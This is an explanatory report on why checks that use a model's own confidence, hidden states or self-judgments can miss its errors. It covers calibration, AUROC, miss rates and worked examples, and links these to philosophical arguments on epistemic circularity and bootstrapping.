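# Circularity in learning when to trust a model from its own outputs and embeddings

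## The problem and the terms it needs

A self-check is any test of a machine-learning model's answers that uses the same model. It may use the model's confidence in an answer, how often the model repeats that answer over several tries, its internal states, or its assessment of its own work. Self-checks are popular because they need no expert or second system and can run on every answer. Their weakness is circularity, a problem philosophers have long seen in using any source to establish its own reliability. Whatever led the model to a wrong answer may also lead the check to accept it, in which case the check adds little evidence beyond the answer itself.

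*UltraReporter for transforming spoken diagnostic cues into structured ultrasound reports* describes a system in which a language model drafts an ultrasound report from a physician's spoken cues. To help the physician decide which parts of the draft to trust, the system looks up the probability that the model assigned to each token (a word or piece of a word). Where a measurement, an anatomical location or a description of disease falls below a fixed threshold, the system highlights the passage and the physician has to verify it. This draws attention to places where the model had strong alternatives, but a wrong measurement to which the model assigned a high probability gets no highlight and looks the same on the screen as a correct one.

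Users of the strongest systems also have to decide which answers to trust. In September 2026, *All evaluations*, a running comparison by the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis, listed 67% as the best accuracy on AA-Omniscience, the firm's test of factual knowledge.

### The model, the check and the labels

In this report, a model is a trained network that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Most research on self-checks concerns large language models, which generate text one token at a time. At each step, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, and a sampling procedure picks one. This choice usually involves chance, so the same question can produce different answers on different tries.

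An answer's confidence is a number representing the probability that the answer is right. It may come from the token probabilities, as in the ultrasound system, or the model may write it out ("90% sure"). In *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, Phalod (2026) instead asks the model whether its own answer is correct. The confidence, called P(True), is then the probability of "True" as the next token, relative to the probability of "False".

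Between input and output, the network computes a series of intermediate representations, layer by layer, each of them a long list of numbers. Such a list is an embedding, or hidden state. A probe is a small classifier that someone trains on embeddings, here to predict whether the model's answer is right. The probe in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) is about as simple as they come. It takes the hidden state h at the last token of a finished piece of reasoning, multiplies each number in it by a learned weight, adds up the products and a constant b, and squeezes the sum into the range from 0 to 1:

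p(error | h) = σ(w · h + b)

The weights w come from training on 100 mathematics problems. For each problem, comparing the final answer with the reference answer shows whether the reasoning ended in an error. The language model itself does not change.

A verifier is a system that accepts or rejects an answer, or scores how likely it is to be right. It can be a probe, a second language model, or the answering model given a new prompt. *Generalized Correctness Models* (Xiao, Patil and colleagues, 2026) defines a "correctness model" just as broadly, as any system that estimates the probability that a given answer to a given query is correct. The broad definition is useful because whether a check is circular depends on where its information comes from, and checks that are built very differently can draw on the same source.

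A corrector is added to a trained model and goes further than a verifier by changing the model's answers or their stated confidence. *Correction of AI systems by linear discriminants* (2018) proposes a corrector that is a simple external classifier. It may read the original system's inputs, internal signals and outputs, but it doesn't change the system itself. *Weakly Supervised Learners for Correction of AI Errors with Provable Performance Guarantees* (Tyukin, Tyukina and colleagues, 2024) formally defines a corrector for classifiers. This corrector takes the classifier's label and features such as hidden-layer outputs, and returns either the same label or a special symbol meaning "rejected". Since it only approves or rejects, it is also a verifier. It learns from labelled examples, and its guarantees require that those examples were not used to build the classifier or choose the features.

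That last condition concerns labels, which cause most of the difficulty with self-checks. An outside label is a right-or-wrong mark obtained without relying on the model under test, for instance by comparing an answer with a reference book or running a program against its tests. A pseudo-label is a mark or target answer that a model produced and that someone then uses as if it were an outside label. A machine can assign outside labels if it grades against a reference. Xiao and colleagues, for example, had a language model grade thousands of free-form answers against the true answers. The grader may sometimes make mistakes, but its marks are based on the reference answers. If it had relied on its own opinion instead, the marks would be pseudo-labels.

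"Bias" here means systematic error, not discrimination, which is its legal meaning. Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describe statistical bias as a systematic distortion, in contrast to random error, which balances out on average. The same contrast applies when a model answers a single question fifteen times. If its wrong answers vary, the variation is a sign that it may be wrong, but if it gives the same wrong answer every time, more sampling only makes that answer look more reliable.

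Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, took the model's most likely answer to a question and drew fifteen more with some randomness. They called a wrong answer "self-consistent" when all sixteen meant the same thing, and "inconsistent" otherwise. Stable error and unstable error are shorter names for these two types. A shared error, by contrast, is one that both the model and its checker make on the same item.

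### Where the model enters its own check

In a self-check, the model can provide the input, give the verdict, or supply the labels used to train the check. It may have only one of these roles or all of them, and the consequences differ a good deal.

The probe on mathematical reasoning takes only the model's hidden state as input, but its labels come from reference answers. Training can therefore find any pattern in the hidden states that goes with being wrong, including patterns that nobody suspected. But training can't add information to the input. If a right answer and a wrong answer leave the same traces in the hidden state, the probe must give them the same score, however many outside labels its builder collects, because the score depends only on that state. Using the model as input therefore limits what a check can detect, without making the check uninformative. Outside labels can be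 used to measure where that limit lies.

When the model is the judge, its knowledge and habits of reasoning directly shape the verdict. *Verification Mirage* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about medical images, tested whether verifiers are more likely to accept wrong answers they produced themselves. Every verifier judged the same wrong answers, which came from six models across five datasets, in a fresh context and with the author's identity hidden. The analysis adjusted for how lenient each verifier was and how persuasive each model's mistakes were. The odds that a verifier would accept a wrong answer were still consistently higher when it had produced that answer itself. Hiding the author's identity therefore does not help much, presumably because the gaps that produced the error are still there when the model judges it.

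Circularity is most serious when the model is the source of its own training labels. A common way to train without reference answers is to sample many answers to a question, take the most frequent one as the target, and reward the model for agreeing with it. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how this goes wrong. When the most frequent answer is wrong, training rewards every sample that repeats it and none of the correct ones. The wrong answer then becomes more frequent, wins the next vote by a larger margin, and is rewarded again. False majorities are also much more common on harder questions, where a user would most want help.

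*When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?* (2026) provides experimental support for this mechanism. A chart-reading model learned from the majority answer among eight of its own, without ground truth. For chart types where the majority was wrong from the start, notably scatter plots, training made the wrong answer more consistent instead of correcting it, although the size of the effect varied between versions of the experiment. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) lists several refinements that filter doubtful votes or intervene before a wrong majority takes hold. It finds that these refinements reduce the problem but leave the reward tied to the model's own distribution of answers.

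Yet this kind of training often works. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, compared the update a model would get from majority votes with the update it would get from true answers, using the same sampled responses. On five models, the two updates pointed in the same direction, within measurement error. Their explanation is that a training step sums over a whole batch of questions, and at practical batch sizes a question's own contribution accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question. Wrong labels on unrelated questions push in unrelated directions and cancel, while right labels push in a common direction. Flipping up to 30% of the true labels at random preserved the update's direction, but flipping the same fraction by a rule common to all questions did not.

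This result makes the picture less gloomy, but the same experiments also show its limits. The match holds step by step, but a model trained on true answers still ended with more accurate majority answers on new problems. Wilson and colleagues also expect pseudo-labels to fail where errors have a common source, such as a widespread misconception. A check that learns from the model's agreement with itself probably has this problem, because its wrong labels all come from one rule, which marks repeated answers as right whether or not they are.

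When a model supplies a check's input but not its labels, the check has limited information about what is true. If the labels also come from the model, the check may have none, because its training and test results would be the same even if the model's settled answers were false. Theory gives some support to the demand for outside labels. In *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025) consider a detector that receives an endless list of true statements and can ask whether any given statement is among the model's outputs. The detector must eventually settle on whether the model produces falsehoods. They prove that this is exactly as hard as identifying a language from examples of its sentences, a classical problem that has no solution for most collections of languages. The difficulty is that a statement missing from the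 list may be false or may not have come up yet. If the list also includes false statements marked as false, detection becomes possible for every countable collection of languages. The theorem concerns unlimited data, so it doesn't show how many labels a working check needs.

### Measuring a check

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right at that confidence. If a model gives 100 answers at 90% confidence and 90 of them are right, it is calibrated at that level. If only 80 are right, it is overconfident by 10 percentage points. A common summary is the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across bins of answers with similar confidence.

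AUROC measures how well a score ranks right answers above wrong ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Suppose two right answers score 0.9 and 0.6, and two wrong answers score 0.7 and 0.3. Pairing each right answer with each wrong one gives four pairs. The right answer scores higher in three of them, so the AUROC is 0.75. Random scores give 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

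A confidence score can be perfectly calibrated without separating right answers from wrong ones. If 700 of 1,000 answers are right and every answer gets a confidence of 70%, the calibration is perfect. But every pair of answers is tied, so the AUROC is 0.5 and the score can't help a user find the 300 wrong answers. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) make this point with a constant confidence of 0.6 in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, and *CALIBER* (2026) warns against reporting calibration error alone for the same reason. A score can also separate right answers from wrong ones without being calibrated, as Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues (2026) stress in *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling*. For example, a score of 0.99 for every right answer and 0.98 for every wrong one ranks them perfectly,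 but it is badly calibrated whenever many answers are wrong.

Nearly constant confidence scores occur in practice. In *Phase-Based Dynamic Prediction of Delayed Cerebral Ischemia After Aneurysmal Subarachnoid Hemorrhage*, a language model predicted which patients would suffer a dangerous complication after bleeding around the brain. Its mean confidence was between 74.0 and 74.6 when it was right and between 73.0 and 73.1 when it was wrong. Predictions at 75 or above had a lower error rate than the rest, but about a quarter of them were still wrong. That error rate is roughly what a confidence of 75 implies, but the score gives a clinician very little help in picking out the wrong predictions.

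Selective answering means using only the answers whose score passes a threshold and withholding the rest. In the notation of *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026), C is the number of right answers given, E is the number of wrong answers given, and N is the number of questions. Coverage is the share of questions that get an answer, (C + E)/N, and risk is the share of those answers that are wrong, E/(C + E). If a model answers all of ten questions and gets seven right, coverage is 100% and risk is 30%. A threshold that withholds two right answers and two wrong ones leaves five right and one wrong, so coverage falls to 60% and risk to 17%. Moving the threshold through all its values traces a risk–coverage curve. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) compares methods by the area under this curve, where smaller is better.

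Keeping risk low can mean discarding many correct answers. Yona and colleagues simulated a well-calibrated model with a 25% error rate and an AUROC of 0.71. To reduce the error rate to 5%, its user had to discard 52% of the correct answers. At an AUROC of 0.85, the upper end of the range they found in published work on factual questions, the user still lost about 28%. The loss became negligible only at an AUROC of about 0.95 or higher.

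The miss rate is the share of wrong answers that a check accepts. Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots*, call it the blind-spot rate and write it as a conditional probability:

β = Pr[verifier accepts | oracle marks the answer wrong]

The oracle is the source of outside labels. The miss rate is the share of wrong answers that the check accepts, so if a model gives 20 wrong answers and the check lets 5 through, the miss rate is 25%. It is easy to confuse with risk, which counts the same accepted errors but as a share of all accepted answers. If a model is right 99% of the time and the check accepts everything, the risk is only 1% but the miss rate is 100%. Neither measures how often a check's alarms are justified. In *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026), about 93% of the errors that AI agents flagged in their own work were real,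 but many other errors went undetected.

A low miss rate alone also doesn't show that a check is useful, since a check that rejects every answer misses no errors. The miss rate should be reported with another measure, such as coverage or the share of right answers that the check accepts. Tyukin and colleagues therefore ask that a corrector guarantee a minimum probability of accepting a right decision and a minimum probability of rejecting a wrong one.

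### A thousand answers

In an invented example, a model gives 1,000 answers, of which 700 are right, 200 are unstable errors and 100 are stable errors. A self-check asks each question several more times and rejects an answer when the repeats disagree with it. For simplicity, assume that the model always repeats its right answers, so the check rejects all the unstable errors and accepts both the right answers and the stable errors. Later the model improves, and 150 of the unstable errors become right answers while the stable errors remain.

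| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 700 | 850 |
| Unstable errors (rejected) | 200 | 50 |
| Stable errors (accepted) | 100 | 100 |
| Accepted answers | 800 | 950 |
| Wrong among accepted (risk) | 100/800 = 12.5% | 100/950 = 10.5% |
| Wrong answers accepted (miss rate) | 100/300 = 33% | 100/150 = 67% |
| AUROC of the check | 0.83 | 0.67 |

The user is better off after the improvement, with more answers to use and a smaller share of them wrong. But the check now reduces the error rate only from 15% to 10.5%, compared with 30% to 12.5% before, and the same 100 wrong answers still get through. The check contributes less because most of the errors it could catch are gone, not because it has deteriorated. If the last 50 of those errors went too, it would accept all 1,000 answers with a miss rate of 100%.

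Good calibration would not be enough to identify the stable errors. Someone with outside labels could find that 87.5% of the accepted answers are right before the improvement, then assign 87.5% confidence to each accepted answer and 0% to each rejected one. These scores would be perfectly calibrated and have an AUROC of 0.83, close to the top of the range that Yona and colleagues report. But all 100 stable errors would have the same 87.5% confidence as the correct accepted answers.

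The numbers are invented, but measurements support the pattern. Tan and colleagues counted errors in nine Qwen and Llama models and found that larger models made markedly fewer unstable errors, while the number of stable errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. Rajput and colleagues found that miss rates with a fixed verifier rose from 0.12 to 0.55 as the answering model became more capable.

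The assumption that the check catches no stable errors is about right for some methods and too pessimistic for others. On science questions to Llama 3.1 8B, Tan and colleagues found that a measure of the model's agreement with itself had an AUROC of 0.88 for unstable errors and 0.46 for stable ones, slightly worse than chance. A probe trained on the same model's hidden states, with outside labels from the same set of questions, dropped only from 0.92 to 0.79, so the hidden states carried some information about the stable errors.

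A builder who lacks outside labels cannot use that trace. Suppose the builder marks each of the 1,000 answers right whenever the model repeats it, then trains a probe on those marks. All 100 stable errors are marked right. A probe that learns the marks perfectly accepts the same 800 answers as the repeat-and-compare check. Testing it against the same marks gives a risk of 0%, but the true risk is 12.5%. More training data of the same kind would only make the builder more confident in the 0% estimate.

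## Whether a source can vouch for its own reliability

A builder who grades a model's answers against the model's own repeated answers, and so measures a risk of 0%, is making an old mistake. Thomas Reid, an eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher, thought using reason to prove that reason is trustworthy was as ridiculous as asking a man whether he is honest. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* explains that the man would say yes whether he was honest or not, so his answer is useless. Most philosophers agree that something is wrong with such procedures, but they disagree about what. This matters for designing a check, because some explanations rule out every check that relies on the source being tested, while others rule out only some.

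### Alston's track-record argument

Alston (1986), in *Epistemic Circularity*, asked whether anyone can show that sense perception is reliable, meaning that it gives people mostly true beliefs in the situations they normally meet. The simplest way is to point to its record:

1. Someone believed, on the evidence of her senses, that there was a goldfinch outside the window, and there was a goldfinch outside the window.
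2. Someone believed, on the evidence of his senses, that there was a tree in front of him, and there was a tree in front of him.
3. The list continues through a large and carefully chosen sample, and 97% of the beliefs in it are true.
4. Therefore, sense perception is a reliable source of belief.

The problem is in the second half of each premise. Somebody has to establish that the goldfinch was there, and the obvious way is to look. Using a camera doesn't avoid this, because somebody has to look at the photograph. The argument that perception must be reliable because it supports successful predictions has the same problem, since people find out whether a prediction came true by observing the result. Alston thought every argument for the reliability of perception probably has this problem, though he did not claim to have proved it. He called a source "basic" if any otherwise convincing argument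 for its reliability must use premises that come from the source itself. Memory, introspection and reasoning are probably basic too.

An argument is logically circular if its conclusion is also one of its premises, as in "p, therefore p". The track-record argument is not logically circular, because its premises are about goldfinches and trees, and none of them states that perception is reliable. The circularity appears only when someone keeps asking the arguer why she accepts the premises, and she eventually has to answer that her senses are reliable. Alston called this circularity "epistemic" because it comes from her situation as a knower, not from the form or meaning of her sentences. A creature with another way to detect goldfinches could use the same premises without circularity.

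Alston also claimed, more surprisingly, that the argument can justify its conclusion despite being epistemically circular. Suppose people are justified in believing what they perceive as long as they have no reason to doubt it. Then the arguer can get justified premises by using her senses, without first having a justified belief that they are reliable. From these premises she can infer that her senses are reliable, a conclusion she had not justified before.

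Alston defended this starting point by arguing that the alternative leads to an endless regress. Suppose that seeing a tree justifies believing the tree is there only if the person also has a justified belief that such experiences are reliable. The same demand would then apply to the experience and the extra belief together, and so on. Some condition has to be enough by itself, and he saw no reason why the experience could not be.

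He conceded that the argument can't persuade someone who truly doubts her senses, because she will doubt the premises as well. It also can't satisfy someone who wants to justify every premise she uses, because she will soon have to include the reliability of perception among her premises, and then the argument becomes logically circular after all.

The most important limit for judging a check is one that Alston described in 1993, in a passage quoted by the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy. A crystal-ball gazer can also construct a track-record argument, compiling an excellent record by looking into the ball again to verify each of her beliefs. The argument therefore shows only that if a source is reliable, its record can be used to show that it is, which doesn't help separate reliable sources from unreliable ones. The encyclopedia describes this as puzzling, given what Alston had already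 granted, and suggests that he had two kinds of showing in mind. An argument may give the person who makes it a justified belief but fail to convince an audience that doubts the source.

Bondy (2011), in *Against epistemic circularity*, thinks that Alston should have rejected such arguments altogether. He compares them to smelling milk with a heavy cold. Fresh and sour milk would smell the same, so the lack of a sour smell gives no reason to think the milk is fresh. Likewise, a track record verified by its own source looks the same whether the source is good or bad. Bondy's conclusion that such arguments never justify anything depends on disputed views about justification. But even without those views, evidence that would look the same either way can't help anyone choose between a good source and a bad one.

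### Roxanne's fuel gauge

Perception is an awkward test case because nobody can do without it. In 2000 the philosopher Jonathan Vogel introduced an example with an ordinary instrument. Roxanne's car has a fuel gauge that is in fact reliable, but she has no evidence about its reliability either way. Briesen, in *Reliabilism, Bootstrapping, and Epistemic Circularity*, sets out her reasoning roughly as follows:

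1. On this occasion, the gauge reads "full".
2. On this occasion, the tank is full.
3. So on this occasion, the reading matches the contents of the tank.
4. After many repetitions: on every occasion so far, the reading has matched the contents of the tank.
5. So the gauge is reliable.

Roxanne's only evidence for the second step is the first. She never compares the gauge with anything else, such as a dipstick. Vogel called this procedure bootstrapping and used it as evidence against reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. Roxanne's eyesight, gauge and methods of inference are all reliable, so every step seems justified under the theory. She would then have a justified belief that her gauge is reliable simply because she had read it many times. Nobody in the story doubts the gauge, and Roxanne just doesn't know whether it is reliable. The problem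 therefore can't be explained by saying that circular arguments fail only because they can't convince a doubter.

*What's the Matter with Epistemic Circularity?* (Barnett, 2013) shows why it is difficult to accept Roxanne's perfect record and reject only her final step. Suppose that the gauge has five possible readings and that an unreliable gauge picks one at random. The chance that it would be right ten days in a row is (1/5)¹⁰, or about one in ten million. Anyone who grants Roxanne ten correct readings can hardly deny that the gauge is reliable. Her mistake must come earlier, when she treats the reading as a fact about the tank.

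In 2002, Stewart Cohen proposed a principle that would exclude this: a source can give a person knowledge only if she knows that the source is reliable. He argued that any theory without this principle makes knowledge of reliability too easy, so the problem is not confined to reliabilism. According to the encyclopedia, however, Cohen's wording still allows Roxanne to gain her knowledge of the tank and her knowledge of the gauge together, at the end of the same circular reasoning. To rule this out, the principle has to require that she first know the gauge is reliable, independently of anything she learns from it.

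The strengthened principle stops Roxanne, but it threatens everyone else too. It seems reasonable to accept both of these claims:

- We can know that a belief from a source is true only if we first know that the source is reliable.
- We can know that a source is reliable only if we first know that some of the beliefs it gives us are true.

Roxanne could check the gauge with a dipstick, but then she would need to know that her eyesight is reliable. To establish that, she would need another source, whose reliability she would also have to establish. Her sources are finite, so she must eventually return to one she has already used. This is a version of the problem of the criterion, which goes back to the ancient Pyrrhonian sceptics. If both claims are true, nobody knows anything. The resulting circle is also logical, which makes it worse than the epistemic circle the principle was supposed to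 prevent.

Philosophers have responded to this problem in several ways. James Van Cleve accepts bootstrapping in order to avoid scepticism. Crispin Wright holds that people are entitled to treat a few fundamental sources, such as perception, as reliable without evidence. Cohen (2010), in *Bootstrapping, Defeasible Reasoning, and A Priori Justification*, revises his earlier view. He imagines testing his colour vision by looking at coloured cards and judging each card's colour by eye. He argues that anyone who can properly reason from "this looks red" to "this is red" already has some reason, before seeing any card, to expect apparent and actual colours to match. Looking at the cards adds nothing to that reason. On this account, Roxanne-style reasoning contains no false step, but it gives the reasoner no new support for her conclusion. Cohen admits that it is surprising to have a reason, before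 any observation, to believe something that could have been false.

The regress is less worrying for a fuel gauge than for knowledge as a whole. Roxanne wants to know about one instrument, and nothing in her situation gives her a reason to doubt her eyesight. She needs a check whose result could differ from the gauge's, and a dipstick provides one, even though it would not satisfy a sceptic.

### Scoring a source and asking it

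Barnett distinguishes bootstrapping from a more direct procedure he calls self-verification. In his example, Raymond visits an island where knights always answer correctly, knaves always answer incorrectly, and fools answer at random. He asks an islander, "Are you a knight?" The islander says yes, and Raymond believes him. Raymond asks about reliability itself, whereas Roxanne gets reports only about fuel, which she accepts and then counts as successes. Raymond could have been told "no", but Roxanne was certain to record a match whatever her gauge read.

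Barnett explains both failures in the same way. He calls his answer reductionist because it reduces the problem of circularity to a more general one. On his view, nobody should believe an unverified source on any subject, including its own reliability. Roxanne therefore goes wrong on the first day, when she believes that the tank is full, and not only when she draws her conclusion about the gauge.

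People can partly trust a source, so Barnett also needs a rule for partial confidence. He uses the source's expected reliability, which is the average of its possible reliabilities weighted by their probabilities. Suppose a source is equally likely to be perfect or to answer yes-or-no questions at random. Its expected reliability is ½ × 100% + ½ × 50% = 75%. If the listener has no other reason to favour either answer, and the source has no bias towards one of them, she should be 75% confident in what it tells her.

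Too much confidence in a source leads to a subtler kind of bootstrapping. In an example that Barnett adapts from Jonathan Weisberg, Charles knows that his barometer is equally likely to be reliable or perfect. If "reliable" means right 95% of the time, he should be 97.5% confident in each reading. Instead, he becomes certain of every reading, counts a hundred successes in a hundred days and concludes that the barometer is perfect. His method would have produced a hundred successes with either kind of barometer, so his confidence that it is perfect should stay at 50%. A hundred matches with an accurate second instrument would have justified raising that confidence to more than 99%, because a barometer that is right 95% of the time has only about a 0.6% chance of being right a hundred times in a row.

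Self-verification can do better. Suppose another visitor, Carol, knows that an islander is either a knight or a fool, with equal probability. A knight is certain to say that he is a knight, and a fool says so half the time. If the islander claims to be a knight, the probability that he is one becomes

(1 × ½) / (1 × ½ + ½ × ½) = 2/3

The islander's claim to be a knight has raised the probability that he is one from 1/2 to 2/3. If he had said that a second islander was a knight, the probability that the second islander is one would have risen from 1/2 to 3/4. The difference arises because a fool can be wrong about another islander by calling a fool a knight or a knight a fool, but he can be wrong about himself only by claiming to be a knight. False claims are therefore more common among favourable reports about oneself than among favourable reports about others, even if the islander is no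 less accurate about himself overall.

The result is worse if the islander could also be a knave. A knave answers every question incorrectly, so he too will claim to be a knight. If all three types start out equally likely, the claim leaves a 40% chance of a knight, a 40% chance of a knave and a 20% chance of a fool. Expected reliability is still 50%, but systematic error is now more likely and random error less likely.

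Barnett uses this case against Keith DeRose, who had defended Descartes' attempt to use reason to establish the reliability of reason. DeRose pointed out that a faculty can also reveal its own unreliability, so its support for itself may be some evidence that it is reliable. Barnett replies that this doesn't help against the possibility Descartes feared, that a malicious demon had made his reason go systematically wrong. Barnett leaves open whether people may trust their own perception and reasoning without verifying them first, even though they may not trust a gauge or a stranger that way.

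### Rules that allow some circular reasoning

If bootstrapping is bad reasoning, there should be a rule that excludes it without excluding much else. Weisberg proposed one called No Feedback. Cohen describes a simplified version, which applies when someone reasons from premises to an intermediate conclusion and from there to a final one. If the premises don't support the final conclusion by themselves, the intermediate conclusion can't support it either. A list of gauge readings doesn't support the claim that the gauge is reliable, so under this rule, beliefs about the tank based on those readings can't support it.

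Weisberg thinks such a rule is necessary even for people who already know their source is reliable. Someone who knows that a newspaper is reliable still can't raise her opinion of it by reading a sentence, believing it and counting it as a success. Cohen agrees that she gains nothing, but he thinks no special rule is needed to explain why. Before opening the paper, she already expected the first sentence to be true, and she learns only what it says by reading it.

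Cohen also objects that No Feedback blocks too much. It would allow someone to know that a card looks red and is red, but not that its apparent colour matches its actual colour, even though this follows immediately. Restricting the rule to inductive steps does not solve the problem. If an oracle guaranteed that colour vision is reliable if it ever works a certain number of times in a row, the last step of the reasoning would be a deduction. The restricted rule would not block it, but the reasoning would be just as absurd.

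Briesen prefers to defend reliabilism by treating bootstrapping as a single process. It often produces false beliefs, because people can use it to endorse bad gauges as easily as good ones, so a reliabilist can reject it as unreliable. This answer depends on describing Roxanne's reasoning as bootstrapping and not as a series of individually reliable steps. Briesen accepts that reliabilists have no settled way of choosing between such descriptions, but points out that they need one anyway.

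Douven and Kelp (2013), in *Proper bootstrapping*, argue that Weisberg's blanket rejection of this type of reasoning is unwarranted and unwelcome, and that fairly modest restrictions are enough to block the argument against reliabilism. They draw on an older discussion in the philosophy of science and cite Clark Glymour's *Theory and Evidence*, which describes how scientists can use part of a theory to test the theory. Douven and Meijs formally define this kind of confirmation. Their definition requires, among other things, that some other possible evidence would have counted against the hypothesis, given the same part of the theory.

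Circular reasoning can meet that condition. For example, a physicist uses a law to calculate a constant from one measurement, then uses the law and the constant to predict a second measurement. She relies on the law throughout, but the second measurement may contradict her prediction. Roxanne's procedure has no such second measurement. Not everyone accepts this kind of compromise. Kallestrup argues that recent attempts to embrace bootstrapped knowledge fail.

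In *Tell Me You Love Me*, Titelbaum reaches a similar requirement with a different argument. He objects to what he calls no-lose investigations, in which a person starts without justification for a claim but knows in advance that the investigation will justify the claim if it is true, and won't count against it whatever happens. In his example, a king wants to know whether a visiting jester is a ladies' man. He orders the jester to tell stories of his conquests, using true stories if he is a ladies' man and convincing inventions if he is not. The king knows in advance that he will hear nothing to the contrary. It would be absurd if he could gain a justified belief simply by ordering favourable evidence.

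### How much a passed check is worth

Probability theory turns this requirement into a measurement. Suppose that a source is either reliable or unreliable and that someone runs a check on it. By Bayes' theorem, the odds that the source is reliable after it passes are the odds beforehand multiplied by a likelihood ratio:

odds after a pass = odds before × P(pass | reliable) / P(pass | unreliable)

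A passed check therefore supports reliability only to the extent that a reliable source is more likely to pass than an unreliable one. The table starts from a 0.5 probability that the source is reliable.

| Check | Pass rate if reliable | Pass rate if unreliable | Probability of reliability after a pass | After a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roxanne's procedure | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | Cannot fail |
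| Fails equally often for both | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Weak check | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.11 |
| Carol's question | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.00 |
| Strong check | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

The check in the second row can fail but is still worthless, because its 5% failure rate is unrelated to the source's reliability. In the third row, the probability that a source is reliable after a pass is 0.95/(0.95 + 0.60), or 0.61, so a pass is modest evidence. A failure is much stronger evidence, because it is eight times as likely for an unreliable source as for a reliable one.

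Before the weak check takes place, the probability of a pass is 77.5%. The confidence levels after a pass and after a failure, weighted by the probability of each result, average exactly the original 0.5. A check can therefore raise confidence only if it could also lower it. Titelbaum's objection is the same idea, stated in terms of justification instead of probability.

A self-check that can fail may therefore provide some evidence, even though it uses the source under test. In Cohen's card test, the colours might have seemed to change while he was looking, which would have given him a reason to distrust his eyes. They didn't, so he has some evidence against unstable colour vision. But if red cards always looked green to him, the test would have had the same result.

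The pass rate for unreliable sources thus depends on what is wrong with them. In an invented case, half of the unreliable sources are erratic and pass the check 25% of the time. The other half make systematic errors and pass 95% of the time, as often as reliable sources do. Together they pass 60% of the time, as in the weak check. After one pass, the probability that the source is erratic falls from 0.25 to 0.08, but the probability that it makes systematic errors rises from 0.25 to 0.31.

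The distinction matters more when the check is repeated. If every unreliable source had an independent 60% chance of passing each time, ten passes would raise the probability of reliability to 0.99. With the mixture, ten passes raise it only to 0.67. Practically all the erratic sources fail at least once in ten checks, but reliable and systematically wrong sources remain in their original proportion of two to one, however many times the check is repeated.

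### The same procedures in machine learning

Scoring a model against its own answers is bootstrapping. In the purest case, an evaluator marks a model's answers using those same answers as the key. Every model gets 100%, so the score is no evidence of accuracy. If the key is the majority vote over several attempts, an individual attempt can disagree with it, so the score gives some evidence, but only about errors that vary between attempts.

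Asking a model whether it is right is self-verification. P(True) does this for a single answer rather than for the model's reliability in general, but the arithmetic is the same. Suppose a model is right 70% of the time and, when asked, accepts 95% of its right answers and 60% of its wrong ones. Its acceptance raises the probability that an answer is right from 70% to 79%. The 60% is the miss rate, which is the denominator of the likelihood ratio. When an error comes from a misconception, the model may accept the wrong answer as readily as a right one, like Barnett's knave.

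The main defences of circular reasoning offer little help here. Alston defended sources that nobody can check without using them, but people can compare a model's answers with reference books, experiments or the results of running a program. Michael Bergmann, whose view Bondy discusses, accepts circular support only where a person neither doubts the source nor ought to. Someone deciding which of a model's answers to trust already has such doubts, or should. Barnett's possible exception covers a person's own faculties, but a model is a source external to its user, like the gauge.

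Both rates in the likelihood ratio also have to come from outside labels. If the model's own verdicts were used as the labels, the model would appear to accept every right answer and no wrong ones.

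## Asking the model whether its answer is right

The acceptance rates in the last example, 95% for right answers and 60% for wrong ones, were invented. Measured results vary widely. Phalod's experiments, described below, put the same question to five models. The AUROC ranged from 0.89 for one model on science questions to 0.36 for another on questions that invite misconceptions, well below the 0.5 expected from guessing.

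### From a question to a number

To obtain P(True), a program first lets the model answer as usual. It then sends a second prompt that repeats the question, presents the answer as a proposal, and asks whether it is correct, allowing only "True" or "False" as a reply. The model doesn't have to write the reply, because the program can read the probabilities of the two words directly. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the usual formula for the confidence c in an answer y to a question x:

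c(x, y) = P("True") / (P("True") + P("False"))

The division excludes the probability given to other tokens. If "True" gets 0.45, "False" gets 0.05 and other words share the rest, the confidence is 0.45/0.50 = 0.9. Capital letters and leading spaces produce several tokens for each word, so Phalod adds the probabilities of the common variants before comparing the two words.

Stated confidence is simpler, because the second prompt asks for a number and a program reads it from the reply. This works even when a company doesn't reveal its model's token probabilities. The answer's own likelihood is the probability the model assigned to the answer's tokens, so it needs no second prompt. Anyone who can compute P(True) can also compute this likelihood, so P(True) is worth the extra step only if it predicts correctness better.

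### The first results

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic introduced P(True) in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022). They tested models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters (the learned numbers in a network). Most of the experiments used models trained to predict text, with no further training as assistants. The tasks included trivia, arithmetic, mathematical word problems and short programs. When the largest model gave its own answer a P(True) above 0.5, that answer was far more likely to be right than its answers in general.

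Without solved examples in the prompt, the P(True) values were poorly calibrated, and typical answers got a value close to 0.5. Kadavath and colleagues then put twenty examples in the prompt, each with a question, a proposed answer and the correct verdict. Calibration became reasonably good, and this seemed to be the main benefit of adding examples. They did less for the AUROC, which measures how well P(True) separates the model's right answers from its wrong ones. The verdicts are outside labels, and they gave the model information about what a confidence of 0.8 should mean on that task.

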